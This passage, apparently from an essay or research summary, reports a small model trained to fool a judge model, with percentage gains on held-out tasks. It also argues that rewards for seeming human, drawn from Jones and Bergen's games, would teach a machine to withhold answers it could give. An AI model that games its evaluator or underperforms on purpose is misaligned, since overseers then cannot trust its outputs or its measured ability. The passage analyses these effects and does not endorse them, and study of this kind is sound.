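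The small model learned to fool its judge more often. In writing database queries, for example, its success rate rose from 66 to 78 per cent. It also gave more correct answers to questions it had not trained on, although its training did not indicate which answers were right. The gains were 12.4 points in common-sense questions, 13.0 in mathematics, 5.4 in programming and 11.9 in database queries. The judge tended to label correct answers as its own, so rewarding the small model for resembling the judge partly rewarded it for answering correctly.

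The same kind of reward can penalize ability when the machine has to imitate people. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators were especially accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness lacked knowledge that any AI would have. Training a machine on such verdicts would reward it for withholding answers it could give.
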